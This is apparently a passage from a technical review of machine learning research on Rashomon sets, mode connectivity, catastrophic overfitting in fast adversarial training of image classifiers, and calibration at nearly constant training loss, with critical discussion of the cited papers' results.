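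Even when Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, the resulting models correlated at only 0.844 with the originals and with each other, probably because graphics processors do not always carry out the same calculation in the same way. However, they held the training recipe fixed rather than the loss. Their models also differed in how often they failed overall, and the choice of pretraining data accounted for about half of that variation. The result is therefore good evidence that a recipe does not determine a model's weak points, but less direct evidence about models with equal loss.

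### Rashomon sets

Statisticians have a name for the set of all models that are nearly as good as the best one. For a family of models F and a tolerance ε, the *Rashomon set* is

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + ε},

where L is the training loss, plus any penalty for complexity, and f̂ is the model in F with the lowest L. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Unlike a level set, a Rashomon set consists of functions rather than weight settings, so all the settings that an exact symmetry connects count as one member.

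Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that a large and varied Rashomon set makes it easier to respond to attacks but harder to keep the training data private. If someone finds inputs that fool the model in use, its operator can switch to another model in the set without retraining. This helps only if the attack does not also work on the replacement.

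They prove that an attack must transfer between models that behave alike. Suppose an attacker alters every example to fool f̂. Let L′(f) be the fraction of altered examples that a model f gets wrong, and H′ the fraction on which f and f̂ give different answers. Then

|L′(f) − L′(f̂)| ≤ H′,

because wherever the two models agree, they are both right or both wrong. If the attack fools f̂ on 90% of the examples, a replacement that agrees with it on 95% of them must be wrong on at least 85%. Disagreement is necessary for resisting the attack, but it isn't always enough, since with more than two possible labels both answers can be wrong.

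How much an attack on one linear classifier harms another depends on the angle between their weight vectors. Let the label y be 1 or −1, the loss be e^(−y w·x), and the weight vectors w and ŵ have length 1. The most damaging attack on ŵ moves each input x a distance η in the direction that most reduces y ŵ·x. This lowers y w·x by η cos φ, where φ is the angle between w and ŵ, and so multiplies the loss of w by e^(η cos φ). When η = 1, the attack multiplies the loss of ŵ by about 2.7 but does not change the loss of a classifier whose weight vector is at right angles to ŵ.

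In their main experiments, Hsu and colleagues used small decision trees, for which they could list the near-optimal models, and attacked the best tree. The more a tree's classifications of the original examples differed from the best tree's, the better it did on the attacked examples. This measure can miss differences between neural networks, because two networks that classify every training example correctly agree on all of the original training data even if they respond differently to an attack.

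Every released model reveals something about the training data. Hsu and colleagues built Rashomon sets of decision trees from 100 records at a time, then gave up to 200 of the trees to a program that tries to reconstruct the records. The program made fewer errors when the trees were as different from one another as possible than when they were all close to the best tree. Releasing more trees makes it more likely that one of them resists a given attack, but it also makes the data easier to reconstruct. Small neural networks showed a similar trade-off. Because the leak comes from releasing models, Hsu and colleagues suggest that organizations keep a varied set internally and publish only a few of its members.

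Another benefit is that the set of models is stable when the training data changes. If the loss is the error rate and K of the n training examples change, increasing the tolerance by 2K/n keeps every model from the old set in the new one. When Hsu and colleagues changed 6% of a data set and increased the tolerance by this amount, over 80% of the models remained.

### Mechanistic mode connectivity

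None of these studies shows that gradually changing a good model's weights can turn it into another good model while keeping the loss low throughout. Paths of low loss often join separately trained networks, a finding called mode connectivity. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) asked whether such paths also exist between networks that rely on different features of the input. For example, one network might recognize birds by their shape and another by the trees behind them.

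Their definition of a shared mechanism assumes that each input is generated from independent factors, such as shape and background. An intervention randomly changes one factor and leaves the others alone. A model is invariant to an intervention if the intervention does not raise its average loss, and two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same interventions. Despite its name, mechanistic similarity therefore describes how models respond to inputs rather than how they work internally. Whether two models count as similar also depends on which interventions the researcher considers.

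To create networks with known mechanisms, Lubana and colleagues added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, whose position indicated the correct class. The box is a spurious cue, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the intended task. Networks trained on images with boxes learned to rely on them, while networks trained without boxes ignored them.

The loss rose sharply along the straight line between two such networks, and reordering the hidden units to match the networks as well as possible did not remove this barrier. But a simple curve could avoid it:

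θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂.

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two networks' weights, and the researchers trained the weights θ₁₂ to keep the loss low all along the curve. As t goes from 0 to 1, a network that relies on the box gradually turns into one that ignores it. The loss stayed low throughout on the data used to find the curve, but not on altered images, such as those with boxes in random places. Earlier theorems imply that a continuous low-loss path always exists if the network has enough spare weights, but not that the path is simple.

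Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss path joins two trained networks, even after allowing for symmetries, then the networks must be mechanistically dissimilar. They prove this only for a network with one hidden layer and simplified data, and support it with experiments on larger networks. The conjecture is also hard to apply with certainty, because finding the best reordering of the hidden units is computationally intractable. They used an approximate method, so a remaining rise in loss along the path could mean only that the hidden units were poorly matched.

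*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that two networks with no loss barrier between them can still have different mechanisms. In the toy model with two correlated inputs, for example, a straight line of zero loss joins weights that treat the inputs very differently.

### Why fine-tuning can leave a spurious cue in place

Lubana and colleagues tried to stop a network from relying on the box by fine-tuning it on images without boxes. With small or moderate step sizes, the network usually stayed connected to the original by a straight low-loss path and still relied on the box whenever there was one. Training on clean images does little to change this, because a network's response to boxes does not affect its loss on images that have none. Large steps did remove the reliance, but they also tend to destroy the useful things the network has learned,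 which makes fine-tuning little better than training from scratch.

Connectivity-based fine-tuning instead pushes the network away from the region that straight low-loss paths connect to the original. It minimizes the sum of three terms:

- **The ordinary loss on clean images**, which keeps the network accurate without the cue.
- **A barrier term**, |1 − L_cue((1 − t)θ + tθ_C)|, where θ_C is the original network, θ the new one, and L_cue the loss on images with the cue. Each step draws t at random from around the middle of the line, so this term raises the loss between the two networks to about 1.
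- **An invariance term**, which brings the network's average internal representation of each class closer together for images with and without the cue.

The table shows test accuracy in percent for networks whose original training set had boxes on 60% of its images. All the methods used the same 2,500 clean images. A network that ignores the box should score about the same in the first three columns, and about 10% (chance) when the box stays but the picture behind it changes.

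| Method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Random picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium steps | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Fine-tuning, small steps | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Retraining the last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |
| The same without the barrier term | 75.8 | 93 | 69.3 | 24.4 |

The method almost eliminated reliance on the box and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two points. Both added terms were useful. In another experiment, networks trained without the invariance term learned to use the cue in reverse, and did worse when the cue was correct than when it was absent.

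Results were weaker on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. When 90% of the original images had a cue, accuracy after connectivity-based fine-tuning was still 73% with the correct cue and 29% with no cue. All the cues in these experiments were artificial and easy to detect. The method also needs some images without the cue, so someone has to know what the cue is.

Connectivity-based fine-tuning does not preserve the loss on the original kind of data. Accuracy on images with correct boxes was 27 points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, and the barrier term is designed to raise the loss along the path between the old and new networks.

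### Different models, and paths between them

D'Amour and colleagues showed that equally good models can behave differently, and so did Teney and colleagues, who trained their models to differ. Neither study shows that a low-loss path connects such models. No such path can connect the decision trees of Hsu and colleagues, because a tree changes in discrete steps. These studies matter most to a developer who can train several models and choose among them.

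Among these studies, the evidence that an existing model can be changed along a path of constant loss comes from Lubana and colleagues. They found curves joining small image classifiers, but they needed both end points to do so. Their results therefore show that a path exists, but not that someone with only the first network could find it.

Evidence for straight paths usually comes from closely related networks. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains that such paths typically require a shared early period of training or a reordering of the hidden units so that they match. Some evidence for curved paths also comes from related networks. According to *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025), the two ImageNet classifiers joined by one well-known path were fine-tuned from the same pretrained network.

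Other properties can change along a path even when the loss hardly does. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reports on networks that shared the first part of their training and then continued separately. If they separated late enough, the loss stayed low along the straight line between them, but its curvature varied by a larger factor than the loss did. Adversarial robustness can also collapse partway along a path between an ordinarily trained network and one trained to resist attacks, even when the ordinary loss stays low along that path.

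## Losing adversarial robustness along a flat path

Adversarial training is the most reliable known way to make a network resist small, malicious changes to its inputs. It alters the training images to fool the network and trains the network to label them correctly. The training loss therefore depends on the attack used to alter the images. If that attack is weak, the weights can move in directions that hardly change the loss but destroy the network's resistance to stronger attacks.

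### Adversarial training with strong and weak attacks

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that minimize the average, over training images x with labels y, of

max ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y), over all δ with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε,

where ℓ is the loss on one image and ε is the most that any pixel may change. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or 8 steps on the brightness scale from 0 to 255. Training uses an attack that approximates this maximum.

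*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes several small steps. Each step changes every pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the loss, then trims any total change larger than ε back to ε. Every step needs a new gradient, so training with PGD-10, which takes ten steps, takes roughly ten times as long as ordinary training.

The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) takes a single full-sized step,

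δ = ε·sign(∇ₓℓ).

FGSM's single large step would produce the worst possible change if the loss rose in a straight line as the pixels changed. But if the loss peaks halfway and then falls back to where it began, FGSM steps past the peak and produces an image the network classifies easily, while PGD's smaller steps stay near the peak. The network then appears robust when tested with FGSM but isn't, an effect known as gradient masking. FGSM training can therefore reach a low loss with weights that resist small changes in general, or with weights that make FGSM a poor attack.

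### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training often works well for a while before accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images. The network has therefore overfitted to the attack rather than to the images. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*.

"Fast is better than free" reports that the starting point of the attack used in training affects robustness. When each FGSM step started from the unaltered image, the trained network was 85% accurate on ordinary test images and 0% accurate under PGD. Starting from a random nearby point, with a slightly longer step, gave 84% on ordinary images and 46% under PGD after 12 minutes of training. Training with seven-step PGD gave 82% and 51%, but took 69 minutes.

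Random starts make a collapse less likely but do not rule it out. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a run with random starts in which the most robust checkpoint scored 55% on clean images, 34% under FGSM and 26% under PGD-10. By the end of training, the clean score had risen to 81% and the FGSM score to 77%, but the PGD-10 score had fallen to 0%. Testing only with FGSM, the attack used in training, would have suggested that the network had become much more robust.

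### Following the weights through a collapse

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, asked where the weights go when this happens. Pan trained ResNet18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and ε = 8/255. Every 100 batches, Pan saved both the current weights w and their running average w̄, which training updates after each batch by

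w̄ ← 0.9995w̄ + 0.0005w.

The average mostly reflects the last few thousand batches, and one epoch (a full pass through the training images) is about 383 batches.

Robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in all three seeds. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations of an image fell from 0.82 to 0, so the FGSM attack used in training no longer changed images in the most harmful direction. With averaged weights, accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 44–46% throughout.

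Pan calls a direction v in weight space *blind* if moving along it hardly changes the training objective L but greatly changes the robustness R, here measured as accuracy under PGD-10. In symbols, for a step of size α,

|L(w + αv) − L(w)| ≤ aα and |R(w + αv) − R(w)| ≥ bα,

where b is much larger than a, and both changes are relative to the function's own level. This defines blindness by measurement, and does not require v to lie in the null space of any matrix.

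To test whether the drift was blind, Pan took 12 pairs of checkpoints from around the collapse and evaluated networks along the straight line from each average to the current weights,

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄),

producing new FGSM images at every point. The training objective stayed within 7.5% of its level on all 12 lines. On the six lines from after the collapse, the network lost 69–77% of its accuracy under PGD-10. Most of the loss came near the far end, after α reached about 0.6 to 0.8. The definition therefore fits the whole step better than it fits a small step away from the average, which barely changes the robustness.

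The line is thus a loss-neutral move with a tolerance of 7.5%, where the loss is the average cross-entropy on FGSM-altered training images. The loss on clean images can change along the line, and so can the altered images, because FGSM produces different images for different weights. The training loss can stay level while the network gets worse at resisting PGD, because the FGSM images become easier to classify.

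### How flat is the path?

The 7.5% tolerance is looser than it sounds. Pan followed the protocol from Pan and Yao's *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which uses label smoothing of 0.4. With the usual form of label smoothing, the target for a ten-class problem is a probability of 0.64 for the right class and 0.04 for each of the others. A network that matches these targets exactly has a loss of about 1.44, and one that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.30. For a loss in this range, 7.5% is between 0.11 and 0.17, an eighth to a fifth of the gap between a perfect fit and uniform guessing.

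Each line also connects the averaged weights to the current weights at the same moment, rather than the weights before the collapse to those after it. Averaging often lowers the loss by itself, which could hide some of the improvement in the training objective that the collapse brings.

The result also depends on how Pan treated the network's normalization layers. These layers rescale the signals inside the network using stored means and variances, which are no longer correct after the weights are averaged. Pan therefore recomputed them on 4,096 training images before each measurement. Without this step, the averaged networks scored at chance level and the effect disappeared. The correction is reasonable, but it means that the stored statistics change along Pan's flat path as well as the weights.

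### Does training push the weights back?

Pan argues that training cannot correct the drift because the loss does not pull the weights back. Where the loss is nearly flat in the direction v, the average training step in that direction is close to zero, and random differences between batches can carry the weights away.

This explains why FGSM training doesn't prevent a collapse, but it is less good at explaining why the collapse happens. A flat loss doesn't push the weights outwards either, so Pan's account relies on random drift. It also has to explain why the averaged weights are safer than the current ones. Pan states that if the drift has no persistent bias, its mean square grows in proportion to the number of steps T, while the mean square of its average shrinks in proportion to 1/T. These two rates belong to different kinds of noise. The mean square of an average does shrink in proportion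 to 1/T when the noise consists of independent fluctuations around a fixed point, but such fluctuations don't grow. In a random walk, the mean square grows in proportion to T for both the drift and its average, and is about a third as large for the average.

The argument therefore supports an average that follows the weights after a delay rather than one that stays fixed, and Pan's data fit this better. The average also collapsed in four of 11 earlier CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, between 6 and 24 epochs later. On CIFAR-100, it did so in all nine runs for which Pan could recover the timing.

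There is also evidence that training pushes the weights towards the collapse. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that FGSM accuracy rises suddenly on both training and test images when PGD accuracy falls, so training against FGSM, the weaker attack, favours the change. In *Subspace Adversarial Training*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2021) computed the gradient of the loss for each image in a batch and found that the average size of these gradients was almost constant before the collapse and then jumped. This does not look like gradual drift through a region of constant loss. Li and colleagues also saw accuracy on clean training images collapse, whereas Pan saw clean accuracy rise, so the two studies disagree about how visible the loss of robustness is.

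The training data can trigger catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) added to each CIFAR-10 image a faint pattern that identified its class. When the pattern was about as strong as the attack, FGSM training collapsed at values of ε where it is normally stable. Much weaker or much stronger patterns did not have this effect. After the collapse, the network relied only on the added patterns. They conclude that the collapse happens because the network can achieve a low loss with easy features instead of learning robust ones.

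Pan also accepts that plain FGSM training has a persistent bias that eventually shifts the average. Random drift therefore does not fully explain the collapse even under plain FGSM training, the method on which Pan measured the blind direction. The evidence is much stronger for the narrower claim that the FGSM loss does little to prevent the collapse.

Training on a stronger attack can restore the lost robustness. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes an experiment that used plain FGSM training but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse occurred, which was enough for the network to recover. Li and colleagues prevented the collapse by restricting how the weights could move. They extracted 80 directions from the weights' path before the collapse, restarted training, and let the weights move only in those directions. Their network reached over 51%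 accuracy under 50-step PGD. This supports Pan's view that a collapsing network leaves the region it had been exploring, whatever causes it to leave.

### The warning window

The angle between the FGSM and PGD perturbations gives some warning of the collapse. In three seeds, its cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches beforehand. This is less than an epoch, so a check at the end of each epoch can easily miss it. The collapse itself took about 75 batches.

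Pan also tracked 1,000 validation images individually. Of those the network had classified robustly, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image did. The images that failed first tended to be those where the correct class had the smallest lead over the next-highest class. Images failed in a similar order in a second training run, with a correlation of 0.48.

Testing with an attack slightly stronger than FGSM may not reveal a loss of robustness. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed, so anyone who tested the network only with three-step PGD would have concluded that it was becoming more robust.

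### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's remedy is to replace the weights with their running average when robustness drops. After each epoch, the procedure measures PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images and resets the weights if accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far. It resets them at most five times, with at least three epochs between resets.

The threshold lies in the narrow gap between normal fluctuations and collapse. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first bad epoch of every collapse it dropped by at least 9.6. Resetting too late is harmful because the average starts to include the damaged weights. On one seed, a threshold of 8 points gave a final accuracy of 50.6% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. A threshold of 10 delayed the reset by one epoch, and the network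 ended at 7.9%.

In the main experiments, Pan applied the reset to a new method rather than to plain FGSM training. The method trains on clean images and penalizes differences between the network's outputs on the clean and FGSM-altered versions. The table compares the method's AutoAttack accuracy, in percent, with results from the benchmark.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
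| Pan's method with resets | 50.45 | 27.15 | 20.47 |
| Best earlier fast method | 50.10 | 26.64 | 19.88 |
| PGD training with averaged weights | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 |

Most of these results are not evidence that the reset helps. It never fired in the main CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet runs, so those gains come from the new training method. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the reset and none collapsed with it enabled, but it fired in only one of those four. The other seed that had collapsed without it also avoided collapse, although the reset never fired. Pan notes that adding measurements during training changes which seeds collapse, and that no collapses in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

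In a better test, Pan reset the weights to the average at epoch 18 without using any alarm. The seed that otherwise collapsed now reached a final accuracy of 50.0%, so the average did contain a robust network. Pulling the weights continuously towards the average was less reliable. A gentle pull failed in one of five runs, and a stronger one ruined training.

The reset fails for plain FGSM training. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 38.3% with the reset, about the same as the 37.3% that Pan and Yao obtained by keeping the best averaged checkpoint from ordinary FGSM training. Without a limit, the reset triggered 68 times in 100 epochs, each time returning to an average that was itself getting worse. Even with the new method, the alarm could not detect one failure, in which a network kept 59% validation accuracy under 10-step PGD while its test accuracy under 50-step PGD fell to 26%.

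All of this evidence comes from small image classifiers, and Pan measured the blind direction only on CIFAR-10. The remedy may work where the average stays robust, but there is no reason yet to assume that the average would stay robust in a large language model.

### A robustness barrier between low-loss networks

Pan's path stays flat for an adversarial loss. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) instead studied paths that keep the ordinary loss low. They joined pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers by a curve with one adjustable middle point, the kind Lubana and colleagues later used, and trained the curve on the cross-entropy of clean images. They then attacked nine networks along each curve with PGD-10.

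The ordinary loss had no barrier on any curve, although it was higher at adversarially trained endpoints, which are less accurate on clean images. The loss under PGD peaked partway along the curve, whether the endpoints were two ordinary networks, two adversarially trained ones, or one of each. The peak was less pronounced between two ordinary networks. Networks on the curve between two robust endpoints were less robust than the endpoints.

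When Zhao, Chen and colleagues trained the curves on PGD images instead, the barrier disappeared between two adversarially trained networks and between two ordinary ones, but remained between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. This shows that some robust networks are connected by paths of nearly constant robustness, but finding such a path requires an attack strong enough to measure robustness during the search. The remaining barrier is weaker evidence that no such path exists between the mixed pair, because a more flexible curve might avoid it.

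The loss under PGD closely followed the largest eigenvalue of the *input Hessian*, which measures how sharply the loss curves as the image changes, with the weights fixed. This curvature is different from the sharpness discussed earlier. Zhao, Chen and colleagues also offer a proof of the link, but it has a gap. The proof assumes that each image's loss is constant along the path, then differentiates with respect to the image. That step requires the loss to be constant along the path for neighbouring images too, in which case the robustness could not change. The correlation is therefore an experimental finding.

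These results are compatible with Pan's. Zhao, Chen and colleagues kept the clean loss low, and Pan found a nearly constant FGSM loss, but robustness to PGD fell in both cases.

### Why a flat adversarial loss can still be desirable

Other research seems to point the other way, finding that a flatter adversarial loss goes with better robustness. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) concerns robust overfitting, a gradual decline in robustness on test images during multi-step training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes this decline from the sudden collapse in FGSM training. In one run with PGD-10, a small CIFAR-10 classifier reached 84% robust accuracy on its training images but 43% on test images. As this gap grew, the PGD loss became sharper along random directions around the weights.

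Adversarial weight perturbation tries to keep the loss flat by training against changes to both the images and the weights. If ρ(w) is the average PGD loss, the method solves

min over w of max over v of ρ(w + v), with ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖ in every layer l.

The limit on the weight change is relative to the size of each layer's weights because of the rescaling symmetry. Each training step alters the images, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most raises the loss on the batch. It computes the gradient at the shifted weights, undoes the shift and updates the original weights. This takes about 8% longer than ordinary PGD training.

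On CIFAR-10, the method raised robust test accuracy from 52.8% to 55.4% at its best point in training, and from 44.4% to 54.7% at the end. It also helped several other adversarial training methods. But a flat loss was not enough to make a network robust. Among the earlier methods compared, stopping training early gave the flattest loss but not the most robust network, because robustness on the training images was still low. A very large γ flattened the loss further but reduced robustness.

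This does not contradict Pan either, because the two studies measure the flatness of different losses. Adversarial weight perturbation keeps the PGD-10 loss low around the current weights. Along Pan's line, accuracy under PGD-10 falls by more than two thirds, so the PGD-10 loss almost certainly rises steeply, even though the FGSM loss does not.

*Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested weight perturbation in training with a weak attack, FGSM, at ε = 16/255. With the original perturbation method, the network reached 88% accuracy on clean images but 0% under AutoAttack. A modified version, which perturbs the early layers more and lets the perturbations accumulate, prevented this collapse and reached 65% on clean images and 16% under AutoAttack. This version also uses FGSM, so training with a weak attack does not always cause the collapse.

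Lin and colleagues also found that the loss became much sharper in random weight directions during a collapse, starting in the early layers. This is compatible with Pan's result, which concerns a single line through weight space at a time.

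## Confidence and calibration at nearly constant loss

Adversarial robustness can collapse at constant training loss because the loss does not measure it. Cross-entropy loss does depend on confidence, since it is calculated from the probability the model assigns to the right answer. A nearly constant training loss therefore limits how much confidence can change on the training data, but the network can still become much more overconfident on new data.

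### What the training loss fixes

A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The *logit margin* of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The margin is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong. With two classes, a margin of m gives the correct class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)).

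To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort n predictions into bins B₁, B₂ and so on by confidence, then calculate

ECE = Σ (|Bⱼ|/n) · |accuracy in Bⱼ − average confidence in Bⱼ|.

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, the accuracy in every bin is 1. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) point out in *Too Sharp, Too Sure* that the ECE on the training data is then the average of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. Since 1 − p is never larger than −log p, the training ECE cannot exceed the training loss. A network that fits all its training data with a loss of 0.0067 has a training ECE of at most 0.67 percentage points, whatever its weights are.

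### Doubling the margins

Training can always lower the cross-entropy further by enlarging the margins, but the gain soon becomes tiny. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 5 on every training example. On test data it is right 95% of the time, with a margin of 5 when it is right and −5 when it is wrong. Doubling the weights and biases of its final layer doubles every margin without changing any predicted class. The table shows the effects of doubling the margins and of shrinking them to 2.94.

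| | Margins of 5 | Margins of 10 | Margins of 2.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 99.3% | 99.995% | 95% |
| Training loss | 0.0067 | 0.00005 | 0.051 |
| Test loss | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Gap between confidence and test accuracy | 4.3 points | 5.0 points | 0 |

Doubling the margins counts as loss-neutral at a tolerance of 0.01 but not at 0.001. The test loss nearly doubles because each wrong answer now has a loss of about 10 instead of 5. The calibration gap grows much less, and larger margins could never raise it above the error rate of 5 points. ECE therefore may not reflect how extreme a model's wrong answers have become.

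*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar effect in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100. Late in training, the test loss rose while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. The paper explains that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss further by becoming more confident.

### Temperature scaling

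*Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes temperature scaling, a simple correction that Guo and colleagues proposed. The method replaces every logit z with z/T, where T is a positive number. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out data. Dividing all the logits for an input by the same positive number preserves their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

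In the example, the best T is 1.70 for the original network and 3.40 for the one with doubled margins. Both then have margins of 2.94 and are perfectly calibrated on the test data, so temperature scaling undoes the doubling.

Temperature scaling is equivalent to dividing the final layer's weights and biases by T, so it can be treated as a change of weights. But the best-calibrated version of this network has a training loss of 0.051, up from 0.0067, so the change is not loss-neutral at a tolerance of 0.01.

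The method also relies on held-out data that resemble the data the model will be used on. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites evidence that calibration deteriorates when the data change, and Morosini and colleagues note that corrections made after training can deteriorate too. With two classes, a single T also cannot change which of two inputs the model is more confident about, so a model that is more confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones will remain so at any temperature.

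### Why calibration and curvature move together

Morosini and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and tracked its expected calibration error (ECE) and sharpness during training. They measured sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix, a common approximation to the Hessian. On the training data, ECE and sharpness both started low, rose together and then fell. Their average correlation over training ranged from 0.63 to 0.92 across five training methods. On test data, the correlation was at least 0.96 for three of the methods, but only 0.15 for AdamW, a widely used optimizer, and −0.10 for a newer one called Muon.

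The proposed explanation is that both quantities depend on the margins. Let Q be the average of e^(−m) over the training examples and K the number of classes. Once the network classifies every training example correctly,

Q/K ≤ training ECE ≤ (K − 1)Q,

and the sharpness is at most 2C²(K − 1)Q, where C is a limit on how fast the logits change with the weights. As the margins grow, Q shrinks, which forces the training ECE down and, if C stays bounded, the sharpness too.

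Making a network flatter does not necessarily improve its calibration. Rescaling a ReLU network can greatly change its sharpness without changing its calibration. In the two-class example, doubling the margins lowers the Gauss–Newton sharpness by a factor of at least 36 but worsens calibration on the test data.

Morosini and colleagues also prove that the test ECE is at most (K − 1)Q, with Q now calculated from the smallest margin within a short distance of each test input. But every misclassified test example has a negative margin, so its e^(−m) is greater than 1. With ten classes, the bound therefore exceeds 1, the largest possible ECE, whenever test accuracy is below about 89%. Their CIFAR-10 networks had test accuracies between 75% and 86%, so the bound places no useful limit on their ECE.

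### Flat solutions and update directions

Morosini and colleagues then tested whether calibration depends more on where training ends or on which directions the updates take. They compared SAM, which seeks weights surrounded by other low-loss weights, with two methods that restrict movement in steep directions. Muon rescales each update so that all directions contribute about equally, and BulkSGD removes the steepest directions. The training ECE peaked lower and fell faster with Muon and BulkSGD than with SAM or ordinary training, which gave similar results.

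They conclude that controlling the direction of updates improves calibration on the training data more than seeking flat solutions does. However, they did not hold the training loss fixed, and the training loss limits the training ECE once the network fits its data. Faster fitting could therefore explain at least part of the advantage. BulkSGD was also unstable, with sharpness reaching the thousands.

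The advantage did not carry over to test data. When they trained ResNet-20, a deeper image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with ordinary cross-entropy, the test ECE was 6.5 points with Muon and 2.0 with SAM. They attribute Muon's overconfidence to margins that are very large on the training images but shrink quickly when an image changes slightly.

The proposed remedy, CalMO, adds two penalties to the loss, one for differences between the network's outputs on clean and adversarially altered images and one for margins that change quickly with the input. CalMO cut Muon's test ECE to 1.9 points and improved calibration with all four optimizers tested, without reducing accuracy. Focal loss, an older method that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently, calibrated better than CalMO with two of the four optimizers.

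These experiments also include the closest thing to a comparison at equal training loss. With SGD, AdamW and SAM, networks trained with and without CalMO all reached 100.0% training accuracy and a training ECE of at most 1.4 points. With ten classes, this implies a training cross-entropy below about 0.04. The networks' test ECE still ranged from 1.7 to 8.1 points. Networks with training losses within about 0.04 of each other can therefore differ a lot in calibration, although these networks came from separate training runs and their test accuracy also varied, from 75% to 85%.

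### Why SAM improves calibration

Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, offer an explanation based on entropy, which measures how undecided a prediction is. SAM computes each update at weights shifted in the direction that raises the loss. Let p be the probability of the correct class at the original weights and q its probability at the shifted ones. They prove that q is smaller than p, provided the loss does not curve downwards too strongly along the shift, and that

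shifted loss ≥ original loss − λH(p) + H(q), with λ = (1 − q)/(1 − p).

Here H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is ½. They argue that because λ is greater than 1, minimizing the shifted loss puts more weight on raising H(p), which discourages extreme confidence.

The inequality is weaker than this interpretation suggests. It gives only a lower bound, and a network can have a low shifted loss without a high H(p). The bound can also be uninformative, because its right-hand side can be negative and a cross-entropy loss cannot. For example, if p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the shifted loss is 0.22 and the right-hand side is −0.04.

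The experimental evidence is stronger. Tan and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet and tested them on both ordinary and corrupted images. They also tested a variant called CSAM, which reduces the loss on examples where the shifted network assigns the correct label a probability above ½. It does this by multiplying the loss by (1 + q)^(−γ), where γ is between 0 and 2. The table gives results in percent for two of their three networks.

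| Network and training method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE with impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SGD | 76.97 | 3.39 | 1.80 | 17.29 |
| ResNet-50, SAM | 77.32 | 1.52 | 1.54 | 6.92 |
| ResNet-50, CSAM | 77.95 | 1.18 | 1.09 | 5.47 |
| Vision transformer, AdamW | 71.35 | 9.72 | 3.66 | 18.63 |
| Vision transformer, SAM | 75.42 | 1.76 | 1.66 | 5.02 |
| Vision transformer, CSAM | 75.91 | 1.58 | 1.34 | 4.75 |

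On ordinary images, temperature scaling gives ResNet-50 most of SAM's benefit without retraining. It helps the transformer too, but SAM still does clearly better. SAM's advantage is largest on images with impulse noise, which turns random pixels into bright or dark specks. Tan and colleagues do not include temperature scaling in the comparison on corrupted images, so it is unclear how much of that advantage would remain over a temperature-scaled model.

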